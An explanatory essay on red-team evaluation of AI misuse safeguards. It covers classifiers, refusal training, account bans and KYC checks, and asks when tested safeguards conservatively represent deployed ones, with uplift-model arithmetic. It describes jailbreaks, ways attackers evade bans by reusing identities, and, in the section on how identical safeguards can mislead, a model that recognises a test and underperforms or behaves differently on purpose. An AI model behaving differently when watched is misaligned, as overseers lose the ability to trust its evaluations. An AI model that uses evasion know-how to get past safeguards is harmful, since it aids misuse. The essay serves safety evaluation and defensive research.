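# Do red-team tests of an AI model's safeguards understate or overstate the protection in deployment?

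## What is tested, and what do users of the released model face?

Companies that sell access to AI models use safeguards to keep users from getting harmful help, for example with growing a dangerous virus or breaking into a company's network. The developer trains the model itself to refuse such requests. Separate programs scan the messages going in and out, and people who keep trying can lose their accounts.

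Safeguards matter more as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the company's model GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. To justify releasing such a model, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold, because it can't argue that the model is too weak to do damage. Much of its evidence comes from a red team, a group of people it pays or invites to try to evade the safeguards so that it can learn how hard that is.

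The red team usually attacks a version of the system that the developer sets up for the test. The safeguards in that version are the tested stack, and those that users of the released model face are the deployed stack. The two rarely match. Testers typically keep accounts that an ordinary user would lose and go through no identity check, and the programs that scan their messages may be older than the released versions.

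### The layers, in the order a request meets them

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer with a set of safeguards that they expect leading AI companies to use. Their list is a useful overview, though a real company may not have every safeguard on it.

An attacker first needs an account. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks tie that account to a real person or organisation through a verified login, a payment card or an identity document. The paper's example is login.gov, the US government's sign-in service. KYC checks help mainly after a ban, because the banned person has trouble opening another account and is likely to attract suspicion while trying. They do little to stop the first harmful request.

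When the attacker sends a message, a separate model called an input classifier scores the text for danger. In the hypothetical system, it runs on every request, immediately rejects the harmful ones and logs the incident. A flag is a record that a classifier rated a message or an answer as suspicious.

A message that gets through reaches the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse certain requests. This refusal training relies on the same network that would write the harmful answer to withhold it. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block. It is universal if it works across a whole class of harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues use a strict definition of universal, under which the attacker must be able to convert any question automatically, or with trivial effort, and get back an answer as good as unrestricted access would give. Universal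 jailbreaks worry developers most because the attacker has to search only once and can then reuse the result.

If the model does answer, an output classifier reads the request and the answer together and can block the answer before the user gets it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, can also steer a reply instead of blocking it. According to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the system can add instructions to the model's prompt when a classifier suspects that someone wants spam or malware.

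Unlike the earlier layers, which each deal with a single exchange, account enforcement acts against the user through a warning, a restriction, a suspension, a ban or a report to the police. In the hypothetical system, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, further ones lead to a warning and then a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. This makes looking for a jailbreak riskier, since failed attempts can lead to penalties as well as taking time.

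Finally, the hypothetical developer patches jailbreaks. It collects those that the output classifiers caught, that people posted online or that outsiders submitted for a cash bounty, and buys others on black markets when the price drops to what a novice might pay. It adds them to the training data and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours. A slower form of monitoring accompanies patching. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions, then searches the summaries for account-level patterns, which can expose misuse that seems innocent one message at a time.

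### GPT-5.5 as a worked example

A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives a fairly complete account of the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly enable unauthorised or destructive actions, such as deploying malware or stealing credentials. It also added a two-tier monitor. A fast topical classifier first checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If so, a second model, the "safety reasoner", classifies the answer using a taxonomy of cyber threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. This presumably saves computing power, since the slower model reads only a small part of the traffic. However, the safety reasoner cannot block anything the classifier fails to pass on.

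OpenAI's account enforcement, which it calls actor-level enforcement, starts when an account reaches a set risk threshold. The account then gets an automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, move it to stricter blocking, cut off its access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban it. The thresholds and practices vary by product.

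Trusted access is a programme that gives verified users fewer restrictions than the general public. For GPT-5.5, the monitor blocks large-scale automated searches for software vulnerabilities, and the chaining of several exploits into one attack, unless the user belongs to Trusted Access for Cyber. The hypothetical system described by Clymer and colleagues uses identity checks to keep banned people out, whereas OpenAI uses them to give verified defenders a more permissive set of safeguards. GPT-5.5 therefore had more than one set of deployed safeguards from the start.

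### What developers have added since

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same structure with some additions. One is the activation classifier, which OpenAI first used on GPT-5.6 Sol. It monitors the model's internal activity as the model writes an answer. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses delivery to the user until a separate check clears or blocks the text. OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model, so a good test result for one model's classifier is weak evidence about the next model's.

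In a second change, OpenAI trained Astra with an additional, stricter refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts it assesses as higher risk. Monitoring of those accounts also takes in more context. Astra can now refuse a question from one account and answer the same question from another, depending on what each has been asking, so a tester using an account with no suspicious history might never encounter the stricter boundary.

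Account type makes an even larger difference in the other direction. On tasks that call for a proof-of-concept exploit (working code that shows a vulnerability is real), Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a tier of OpenAI's trusted-access programme. But even under Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests.

OpenAI also added a misalignment monitor, which checks for signs that the model is acting outside its user's instructions. It runs in ChatGPT, in the coding tool Codex and in one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, but not in an older interface where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. The two-tier misuse monitor, by contrast, covers all conversations.

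OpenAI was still changing its safeguards in November 2026, when it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's statement that it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks decline. OpenAI had also strengthened its protection against distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first one's output and gets similar skills without the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers trying to recover the model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

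Anthropic sells one model under two names, with different safeguards for different kinds of user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, describes Claude Fable 5.1 as the general release, with extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with a different level of safeguards. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a small technical site, reports that only verified organisations and certain enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2. It also reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. If that is right, users benefit, but the blocking behaviour changed within about ten weeks, so a red-team result for the September safeguards may not apply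 to the November ones.

### What goes into a safeguard evaluation

Clymer and colleagues describe a safeguard evaluation that builds on a procedure from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Threat experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the realistic paths to harm. The developer protects the model with "proxy safeguards", which are similar to those it plans to deploy. A red team with at least the resources that the expected attackers would have then tries to get the requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards).

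The result is a curve for each tester, R(t), which gives the number of requests the tester has had answered after t hours of work. The evasion time for n requests is the smallest t at which R(t) reaches n. A developer can compare the evasion time with the effort a real attacker would be willing to make, which is hard to do with only the percentage of blocked prompts.

Testers often get help that attackers lack. For Astra, OpenAI gave four outside red-teaming firms partial, or "grey-box", access to the system. They could see the results from different stages of the safeguard stack for each request, which an ordinary user has to guess.

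A capability test, by contrast, measures what the model could do for someone if no safeguards restricted it. Refusals would hide some of that ability, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer everything, or switch the classifiers off. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, ran its capability tests of Astra with the production classifiers off. For its question sets, it reported accuracy only on the questions the model did not refuse, so that refusals would not count as wrong answers.

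### Three ways to set up the test

Developers can run a model in many partial configurations, but three are enough to show what is at stake in a release decision.

| Configuration | What it can tell the developer | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | How much harm the model could enable, and so how much the safeguards have to prevent | How hard it is for a user to get that help |
| Message-level safeguards (refusal training and classifiers), no account enforcement | How long skilled people need to get harmful answers | How far bans and identity checks would slow them down |
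| Full production system | Whether the layers work together on the accounts that users really have | How well each layer would hold alone, or against an attacker with a supply of fresh accounts |

A common variant, the refusal-trained model with no classifiers around it, falls between the first two rows. In one of OpenAI's tests of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, and Astra refused 97.3%. Other AI models had generated the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, and GPT-5.6 Sol had classifiers behind it in production. The comparison is decent evidence that refusal training improved, but very weak evidence of how often a user of GPT-5.6 Sol could have obtained dangerous biological help.

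In a milder case, OpenAI used a test of the model alone to predict behavior in deployment. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it had the model write new replies to past conversations and estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns might violate the policy on harassment. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because the estimate left out every other layer of the stack. The missing layers are a sound reason to expect a lower rate, but the prediction also depends on the model behaving in deployment as it did in the simulation, and OpenAI acknowledged that its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

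Clymer and colleagues prefer to leave account bans out of the main test and measure their effect separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks and produce more erratic results. But the developer must then estimate how much protection bans would add.

Testing the full system avoids that estimate, but testers learn less about each part. If the developer bans a team's accounts on the first morning, the test shows that enforcement works against that team, but the team has barely tested the classifiers. Some layers also barely exist before launch, since patching depends on attacks that real users have yet to make. Still, only a test of the final configuration can catch mistakes in how the developer has assembled it, and testers can't always complete one. UK AISI could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards because of a configuration problem in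 the version that OpenAI supplied.

A red-team test is conservative if real protection is at least as strong as the test suggests. Leaving out bans and identity checks tends to make a test understate protection, while a classifier that is weaker in the product than in the test, or a class of accounts with looser rules, tends to make it overstate protection. When can a developer treat the tested safeguards as a conservative guide to the deployed ones?

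## What makes a tested set of safeguards a conservative stand-in?

Clymer and colleagues treat this question as one step in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case, which requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Red teams and ordinary users use a model in different environments, so the developer has to argue that red-team results hold in deployment. Clymer and colleagues make this an explicit claim, C2.2.1.3.

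### Where the claim sits in the safety case

The hypothetical developer wants to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, doesn't raise the expected harm from some class of disasters above a threshold. It might measure harm in deaths or financial damage per year. It argues that the assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one route, such as making a pathogen. A novice here is a "lone wolf" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer argues that its safeguards and procedures keep the risk from that route below the threshold, and that it will maintain the safeguards.

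Red-team results enter through claim C2.2.1, which says that the main evaluation, the red-team test run without real bans, is conservative. Four narrower claims support it (the paper's numbering starts at 2):

- **C2.2.1.2:** The harmful requests in the test represent what attackers on this route would ask for.
- **C2.2.1.3:** The safeguards in the test are a conservative proxy for the safeguards in deployment, leaving out those that the developer evaluates separately. In this case those are account bans and KYC checks.
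- **C2.2.1.4:** The testers are more competent on average than novice attackers, have comparable resources and have good reason to try hard.
- **C2.2.1.5:** The model behaves in the test as it does in deployment.

Bans come under a separate claim, C2.2.2.

C2.2.1.3 is easy to defend in the paper's example because, by stipulation, the two sets of safeguards differ in only one other respect, how often the developer patches jailbreaks, and experts judge this difference to be conservative. The example therefore shows the form of the argument but is not evidence that any real product meets the claim. A real developer would also have to account for classifier versions, product settings and account types.

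### How a test with identical safeguards can still mislead

A developer can avoid the problem by testing exactly the system it will release. C2.2.1.3 then holds automatically, but the result could still be wrong if one of the other three claims fails.

Some requests are too dangerous to show to testers, so a developer may substitute milder ones. It then has to show that it trained its safeguards to refuse the substitutes as thoroughly as the originals. Clymer and colleagues also want the developer to hide the test requests from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise fit the safeguards to the test. Real tests use few requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers a later version of Anthropic's classifiers, used eight target queries from various harmful categories. Anthropic also used one set of eight questions in bounties against three generations of its biological-weapons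 classifiers between April and September 2026. Reusing the questions makes the generations comparable, but eight questions cover only a small part of what an attacker might want to know, and testers who return for a later round may already know the answers.

Results also depend on who does the testing and how. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all significantly change what it finds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds the length of the exercise and the choice of tasks, and warns that people commonly rely on such studies without a clear idea of where the studies' assumptions stop applying. A weak team given a week would find little even if it tested the exact production system, and the developer would learn little from its failure about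 what a stronger team could do in three months.

Finally, the model might recognise that it is being tested. If it then refuses more than usual, the red team needs longer than a real attacker would, and the developer overestimates the protection. Clymer and colleagues set this worry aside partly because language models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. Developers need fresh evidence of this for every new model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers it a real possibility that a model will deliberately underperform when it detects a test.

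Kaur also gives a statistical reason for caution. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a system gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts or to 1 in 2,000. It runs 520 independent prompts and gets no harmful answers. This is weak evidence against the higher rate, because it multiplies the odds of that rate by 0.77, and a factor of 1 would mean no evidence. The calculation applies to fixed lists of prompts, and a skilled team that adapts its attacks can learn far more from each attempt. But testing with the same safeguards used in deployment doesn't improve the statistics of either kind of test.

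Since the main evaluation needs all four claims to be true, small doubts add up. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that high confidence in a top-level claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim below it. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the four claims, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 66% sure that all four are true. Independence is doubtful, though, because a rushed test might have both weak testers and outdated classifiers. Depending on how the doubts overlap, the combined figure could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that people outside the company look for reasons why a claim in the safety case might be false ("defeaters"), but it acknowledges that credible numbers for confidence are very hard to get.

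### An exact meaning for "conservative"

A tested stack is conservative if, for every number of requests, the evasion time in the test is no longer than in deployment. With E(r) as the evasion time for r requests, the condition is:

```
E_test(r) ≤ E_deployed(r)   for every r
```

The words "for every" are necessary because a test can be conservative for a short list of requests and misleading for a long one. Suppose each request takes half a day of evasion in the test, but attackers in deployment find a universal jailbreak after 15 days and every later request takes no extra time. Getting 10 answers then takes 5 days in the test and 15 in deployment, so the test understates the protection. Getting 60 answers takes 30 days in the test and still only 15 in deployment, so the test makes the safeguards look twice as strong as they are.

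Evasion time also varies from person to person, which is why Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as a random variable. "No longer" then means that, by any given time, the share of testers who have had r requests answered must be at least as large as the share of real attackers who would have. Comparing average times isn't enough, as an example below shows.

Developers also need to measure accurately how long each jailbreak takes. In the tests described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, participants self-reported the time they spent on each one. If participants overstate their hours, the safeguards look stronger, even when the tested safeguards match the deployed ones exactly.

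### From evasion time to risk

Twenty days of extra work may or may not put an attacker off. To work out how much a given delay reduces risk, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model, which has these inputs:

- **a** is the expected number of misuse attempts in a year. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it.
- **D** is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
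- **T** is the time an attacker is willing to invest, which varies between attackers, and **f_T(t)** is its probability density.
- **p(t)** is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time t. It has three versions: **p_none** with no AI assistant available, **p_pre** with an unprotected assistant and **p_post** with a protected one.
- **r** is the number of requests the attacker has made so far, and **Q** is the number per day that a novice would make to the unprotected assistant, so r/Q is a length of time.
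- **E(r)** is the evasion time for r requests.

Experts on the threat estimate a, D, T and p_none. They use capability tests to estimate p_pre and Q, and E(r) comes from the red team. In each situation, the risk is the number of attempts, times the damage, times the average chance of success over all the attackers:

```
Risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt
```

The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (The paper prints p_pre in its formula for the no-assistant risk, but its own definitions call for p_none. The formula as printed would give an uplift of zero or less for any safeguards whatsoever, because safeguards in this model can only slow attackers down.)

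The red-team result enters through one equation:

```
p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)
```

With an unprotected assistant, an attacker makes r requests in r/Q days and then has some chance of success. With safeguards, the same requests give the same chance of success, but the attacker needs an extra E(r) days to get past the safeguards, for a total of r/Q + E(r) days. If the test's evasion times are too long, the attacker appears to progress too slowly and the estimated risk is too low.

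This relies on simplifying assumptions, for example that attackers ask the same questions in the same order as they would with an unprotected assistant, and that the assistant affects risk only by saving them time. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can make each of them conservative. They also call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

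### An invented example

Suppose a novice attacker makes 3 requests a day and can succeed only after getting 60 answers. Without safeguards, getting them takes 20 days. Evading the safeguards adds 40 days in the test but only 10 in deployment. The time attackers are willing to keep trying follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the share still trying after t days is e^(−t/30). For simplicity, the example ignores the two-week minimum.

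| | Evasion time | Total time needed | Share of attempts lasting long enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 days | 20 days | 51.3% |
| Safeguards as tested | 40 days | 60 days | 13.5% |
| Safeguards as deployed | 10 days | 30 days | 36.8% |

The number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success with all 60 answers are the same in each row, so they cancel out, and the test understates the risk by a factor of 36.8/13.5, or about 2.7. According to the test, the safeguards stop almost three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have lasted long enough, but in deployment they stop a little over a quarter.

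How much the test understates the risk depends on how patient the attackers are. The test overstates evasion time by 30 days, which equals the attackers' mean effort, so it understates the risk by a factor of e, or about 2.7. With the same 30-day error, the factor would be 7.4 if attackers' mean effort were 15 days, and 1.4 if it were 90 days. A developer that knows roughly how far off its test is therefore also needs an estimate of how soon attackers give up to work out the effect on risk.

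The error in the uplift is proportionally larger than the error in the risk. Suppose the same attack takes 90 days without an AI assistant, and 5.0% of attempts would last that long. The uplift is then 8.6 percentage points according to the test and 31.8 in deployment, which is 3.7 times as large. Developers often lack the no-AI figure needed to calculate uplift. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) find that red-team reports rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could do with ordinary tools such as web search.

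The example also shows that a test can understate the risk even when attackers take longer on average in deployment. Suppose everyone still needs 40 days to evade the safeguards in the test, but in deployment half of the attackers need 5 days and half need 85, for an average of 45. Then 43.5% of attempts in the fast group and 3.0% in the slow group last long enough, or 23.2% overall, compared with 13.5% in the test. The real risk is 1.7 times the estimate because the faster attackers add more risk than the slower ones remove.

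### Does removing a layer always make a test conservative?

A test without account bans seems to understate the protection in deployment. A harmful answer has to get past every layer of safeguards, so if the developer removes one, every attack that worked before still works and others may start to work. Developers use several layers for a similar reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that when one layer fails, the others may prevent harm.

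The argument is correct as long as nothing else changes. It applies fairly well to account bans and identity checks because these measures mostly work separately from the safeguards that read messages. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* calls these measures access safeguards, which keep attackers out of the system. System safeguards withhold harmful help from people who are already in. A developer can often get a meaningful result by testing the system safeguards without the access safeguards, but the result is conservative only if some further conditions hold.

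#### The remaining layers are no stronger than in deployment

Suppose that the 40 days in the invented example come from testing refusal training and a strict classifier, with bans switched off. The product has a weaker classifier, so the same message-level safeguards take only 5 days to evade, and bans add another 5. The test therefore overstates evasion time by 30 days, even though users of the product face one more layer than the testers did. Leaving out the bans lowered the test result by only 5 days, while the stricter classifier raised it by 35.

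Differences between versions can cause this kind of problem. Anthropic's 2025 report on its stricter "ASL-3" protections lists red-team results on earlier classifier versions separately from tests of the pre-release ones. This separation is right because a result for an old classifier is conservative only if the new one is at least as hard to evade. Newer classifiers often are, but a developer may have retuned one to block fewer legitimate users, which can make it easier to evade.

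Removing a layer can also make the remaining ones stronger. If OpenAI tested GPT-5.5's two-tier monitor without the fast classifier and had the slower safety reasoner read everything, the tested system would have one layer fewer but would catch harmful answers that the classifier would have failed to pass on. The intuition that removing a layer weakens protection assumes that layers only block things, but the fast classifier also limits what the reasoner sees. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) warns that combining components that each work correctly alone can create new vulnerabilities, which a test that leaves out one of those components will miss.

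#### The testers know as much as real attackers and try as hard

If testers know less than attackers will, the test overstates protection, no matter how many layers of safeguards the developer removes for the test. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a developer that plans to publish a description of its safeguards at launch but doesn't show it to the red team. Testers also need the same tools as attackers, including the internet, other AI models and a cash budget.

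Testers' motivation is harder to check. Employees may not want to delay a release, testers who own shares in the company could lose money if they succeed, and others get bored. The paper's hypothetical developer therefore pays its contractors a bonus for increasing the estimated risk, drops those who do much worse than their colleagues, and pays bounty participants only for requests they get the model to answer. Switching off bans could also weaken motivation, because testers would no longer have a reason to be careful. In the paper's main evaluation, a tester who would have lost an account is told so and given a time penalty.

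Even a well-informed team knows only what people have discovered so far. After release, many more people look for jailbreaks, and someone who means no harm may post one that a novice can copy. The novice's evasion time then falls from weeks of searching to the time it takes to find the post. The claim above C2.2.1 in the safety case therefore covers only the next month, and the developer commits to keep testing and to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In a simulation with example parameters, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, which leaves enough time for a correction. The authors concede that the approach is hard to justify for attacks that need few requests or can succeed within days.

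#### The developer takes no credit for a layer it hasn't measured

A developer can treat an omitted layer as a safety margin and report only what it measured, or it can estimate how much time the layer adds and include that in the total. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises the safety case, recommends the second approach when testing everything at once is impractical.

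The second approach has stricter requirements. Suppose a test without bans gives 40 days, and the developer guesses that bans add 20 and reports 60. If the message-level safeguards do take 40 days to evade in deployment but bans add only 5, the true figure is 45. The test was conservative, but the guess made the reported figure an overestimate. This is why C2.2.1.3 leaves bans out of both the tested and the deployed safeguards when comparing them. Once the developer adds time for bans, bans can no longer make up for a classifier that was stronger in the test than in the product.

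A developer might make the same mistake less obviously by admitting that its deployed classifier is somewhat weaker than the tested one but saying that account bans more than make up for this. The developer may be right, but it needs to have measured both how much protection is lost with the weaker classifier and how much the bans add.

### When a test is too conservative

A developer could ensure that these conditions are met by giving the testers every advantage, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies unnecessarily. In the invented example, swapping the two evasion times would make the test overstate the risk by a factor of 2.7. The developer might then delay a product that was safe enough or add restrictions that mainly affect legitimate users.

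Cautious choices also compound. A choice that takes 10 days off the evasion time multiplies the estimated risk by 1.4. That may seem a reasonable margin, but five such choices multiply the risk by 5.3. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell how much of it comes from the margins rather than the model.

An extremely generous test may also stop distinguishing good safeguards from bad ones. Kaur illustrates this with made-up success rates. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a failure against a particular system raises the odds that it is safe ninefold. If the success rate against safe systems is 85% instead, five independent failures raise the odds only about 7.6 times. Giving testers more help can move a test towards the second case, in which they defeat almost every system and the developer can't tell which ones need more work.

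Developers can make a test more or less conservative by changing its rules. In the most realistic scoring that Clymer and colleagues consider, testers don't know the right answers and are penalized heavily for each wrong submission, much as a real attacker would lose time by acting on bad information. Their safety case uses a version more lenient to testers, with no penalty but a limit of one submission every five minutes. The most conservative option is to tell testers the answers in advance so that they can see at once where the model has gone wrong.

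The paper's main evaluation is also conservative because it lets testers start with the easiest requests, whereas an attacker needs particular answers at particular stages. Making testers follow a realistic order would give a less conservative result that could still err on the safe side, but the developer would first have to work out what that order is.

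## How are account bans left out of the test and then counted?

A red team that can lose its accounts spends much of its time replacing them. If a tester loses an account after every two and a half hours of attack and needs five hours to open another, two thirds of the tester's time goes to getting accounts, and the developer is paying a jailbreak expert for work that doesn't need one. The results also depend more on luck, since one of two equally good testers may happen to find an easy way back in. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure the effect of bans separately.

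### The main evaluation and the ban evaluation

In the main evaluation, testers attack the refusal training and the classifiers, but the developer doesn't actually ban their accounts. When a tester does something that would lead to a ban, the developer tells the tester, adds hours to the tester's recorded time and lets the work continue. The extra hours lower the estimated risk, which lowers the contractors' bonus, so they still have a reason to avoid flags. The developer also instructs them to evade both the refusals and the monitoring that leads to bans.

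The number of hours to add comes from the ban evaluation, in which a separate red team looks for ways around the KYC checks. The developer recruits and pays this team by the same standards as the main one. The team can't try illegal ways of regaining access, such as signing up with someone else's identity document, so experts judge how much difference those would make. In the safety case, the team's results and the experts' adjustment support claim C2.2.2, that the developer has conservatively estimated how much time bans add.

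Clymer and colleagues note that a developer has to do this only once for a given set of KYC measures, and that existing studies may already provide the answer. But a small change to the sign-up rules can make the old result useless. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Tor, an anonymity network that limits how many relays (the servers that carry its traffic) can share one internet address. In 2023 Tor raised the limit from two to eight. In the paper's model, this cut the cost of running a quarter of one class of relays by between 8% and 72%, depending on the price of an address relative to the cost of running a relay. A developer that lets people open more accounts per phone number should therefore expect to repeat its ban evaluation.

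The paper is slightly inconsistent about what the main evaluation covers. In the summary of the safety case, claim C2.2.1.3 excludes both bans and KYC checks when comparing the tested safeguards with the deployed ones. In the full version, it excludes only bans. The summary fits the method better, because the ban evaluation measures how long KYC checks delay people. The difference matters mainly for how that delay is counted. If testers had to pass KYC checks during the main evaluation, the developer shouldn't count those hours again in the ban penalties. If they didn't, the penalties cover the checks for replacement accounts but not for the first account, which makes the estimate slightly conservative.

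### A worked example

The method comes down to a short formula. For a given tester, A(r) is the hours of attack it takes to get r requests answered, B(r) is the number of would-be bans along the way, and h is the hours needed to replace an account:

```
E(r) = A(r) + h · B(r)
```

Take an invented tester who gets 60 requests answered in 30 hours, with 12 would-be bans. If a new account takes 5 hours, the total is 30 + 60 = 90 hours. If it takes half an hour, the total is 30 + 6 = 36 hours. Most of the bans come early, while the tester is still looking for something that works:

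| Requests answered | Hours of attack | Would-be bans | Total at 5 hours per account | Total at half an hour per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9 | 65 | 24.5 |
| 30 | 26 | 11 | 81 | 31.5 |
| 60 | 30 | 12 | 90 | 36 |

These totals can go into the earlier uplift model, in which attackers are willing to keep trying for 30 days on average. If they work eight hours a day, having to spend 30 hours on evasion would stop about 12% of the attempts that would otherwise have lasted long enough. Bans raise this to 31% if an account takes 5 hours to replace, but only to 14% if it takes half an hour. So even with a flawless main evaluation, the developer would not know whether enforcement more than doubles the protection or hardly changes it.

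Now suppose the tester is a real attacker who has found a universal jailbreak and passes it on. A second person spends 2 hours learning to use it and loses one account. This person needs 7 hours instead of 90 if each lost account adds 5 hours, and 2.5 hours instead of 36 if it adds half an hour. Both are reductions of more than 90%. At 5 hours per account, the time lost to bans falls from 60 hours to 5, because most of the bans came from the search for a jailbreak, which the second person skips. With these totals, the safeguards would stop at most 3% of attempts.

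The 90 hours is therefore the time spent by whoever finds the jailbreak. If testing continues after release, a tester who uses a published jailbreak will produce the 7-hour result. Before release, there is no published jailbreak to use, so the total describes only people who start from nothing.

### Whether testers get the right number of bans

A ban worsens a tester's score and reduces their bonus, but a real attacker who is banned loses an evening's work and perhaps some money, and may attract police attention. Testers will therefore probably take more risks and trigger more flags than a careful attacker would, which makes the total too high and leads the developer to overestimate the protection.

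Suppose there is also a slower approach that takes 45 hours of attack but leads to only 3 bans. The fast approach takes less total time if each new account takes half an hour (36 hours against 46.5), but more if each takes 5 hours (90 hours against 60). Testers who assume that new accounts take little time will choose the fast approach. If the ban evaluation then shows that each account takes 5 hours, the developer will report 90 hours, although an attacker using the slower approach needs only 60.

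The opposite mistake also makes the safeguards look too strong. If testers expect each ban to set them back 5 hours, they will take the careful approach. If an account really takes half an hour to replace, the developer reports 46.5 hours, while an attacker who doesn't mind losing accounts needs 36. Attackers can choose whichever approach is fastest given the real time it takes to replace an account, and testers who have the wrong time in mind may choose another. The remedy is to run the ban evaluation first and tell the testers in the main evaluation how much time each ban will add. Testers are supposed to be more skilled than novices, which lowers the total, but the two errors would cancel out only by luck.

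A simulated ban also has to reproduce what happens after a real one, when the attacker returns with a new account that has no suspicious history. If the tester continues on the old account, its history can lead to more refusals from a model like GPT-6 Astra, which refuses more when OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk. The tester would then face a stricter model than the returning attacker does, and the measured hours of attack would be too high. The developer can avoid this by giving the tester a clean account after each simulated ban.

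The timing of bans also matters. If real bans wait for a human reviewer, an attacker might get a whole day's answers from an account that the test would have cut off at once, and so lose fewer accounts than the tester did. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* suggests pausing users who have many requests waiting for review, which would close most of this gap. If the developer does this, the test's imitation ban should start at the pause.

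### Whether each account takes that long

The ban evaluation supplies h, and the formula then multiplies it by the number of bans. Both steps can go wrong.

An attacker can use every legal route open to a law-abiding team, as well as illegal ones. If the team is competent, its time is therefore an upper limit on the attacker's, and the experts' adjustment can only lower the figure, possibly by a lot. In the example, a team restricted to legal routes might need 5 hours when an attacker who buys an account needs half an hour, and the reduction from 90 hours to 36 would then depend entirely on expert judgement. I would not put much weight on such a ban component unless the developer also had some evidence from real account markets.

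Multiplying also assumes that the twelfth account takes as long to set up as the first. People learn, so an attacker might need 5 hours to work out how to get back in and half an hour each time after that. Twelve replacements then take 10.5 hours instead of 60. But the attacker may also run out of phone numbers, payment cards or willing friends, and then later accounts take longer. Evaluators have to follow a team through a series of bans to find out which effect is larger.

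#### Accounts that share a phone number or document

An attacker can also spread the work of obtaining a resource over several accounts. A service may require a resource, such as a verified phone number, for every account, but if one resource can support several accounts, the attacker needs less per account than the service intends. Maleki and colleagues call this problem identity amortization. Suppose 4 of the 5 hours go on obtaining a phone number that can support four accounts, and the remaining hour goes on each account separately. Twelve accounts then need three numbers and take 3 × 4 + 12 × 1 = 24 hours instead of 60, which reduces the total from 90 hours to 54.

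Maleki and colleagues use published phone verification prices from 2013 and 2014 to calculate that multiplying the cost of one account by the number of accounts overstates the cost of a large batch by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They present this as an illustration, not a measurement of current attack costs. Their model covers only accounts that exist at the same time and leaves out the reuse of a phone number after a ban. This omission is important here because a developer can block the number along with the account.

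If the developer does block the number and closes every other account on it, sharing no longer helps. The attacker needs a new number after each ban and is back to 60 hours. An attacker who had opened four accounts on each number in advance would lose all four at once and need more than 60 hours. Redwood Research would go further and consider banning a banned user's close associates, at least temporarily. When one ban leads to the closure of linked accounts, the formula understates the time a ban adds for the attacker, provided the ban team worked with accounts that the developer had no reason to link. If the team did have to overcome the linking, its hours already include the effect.

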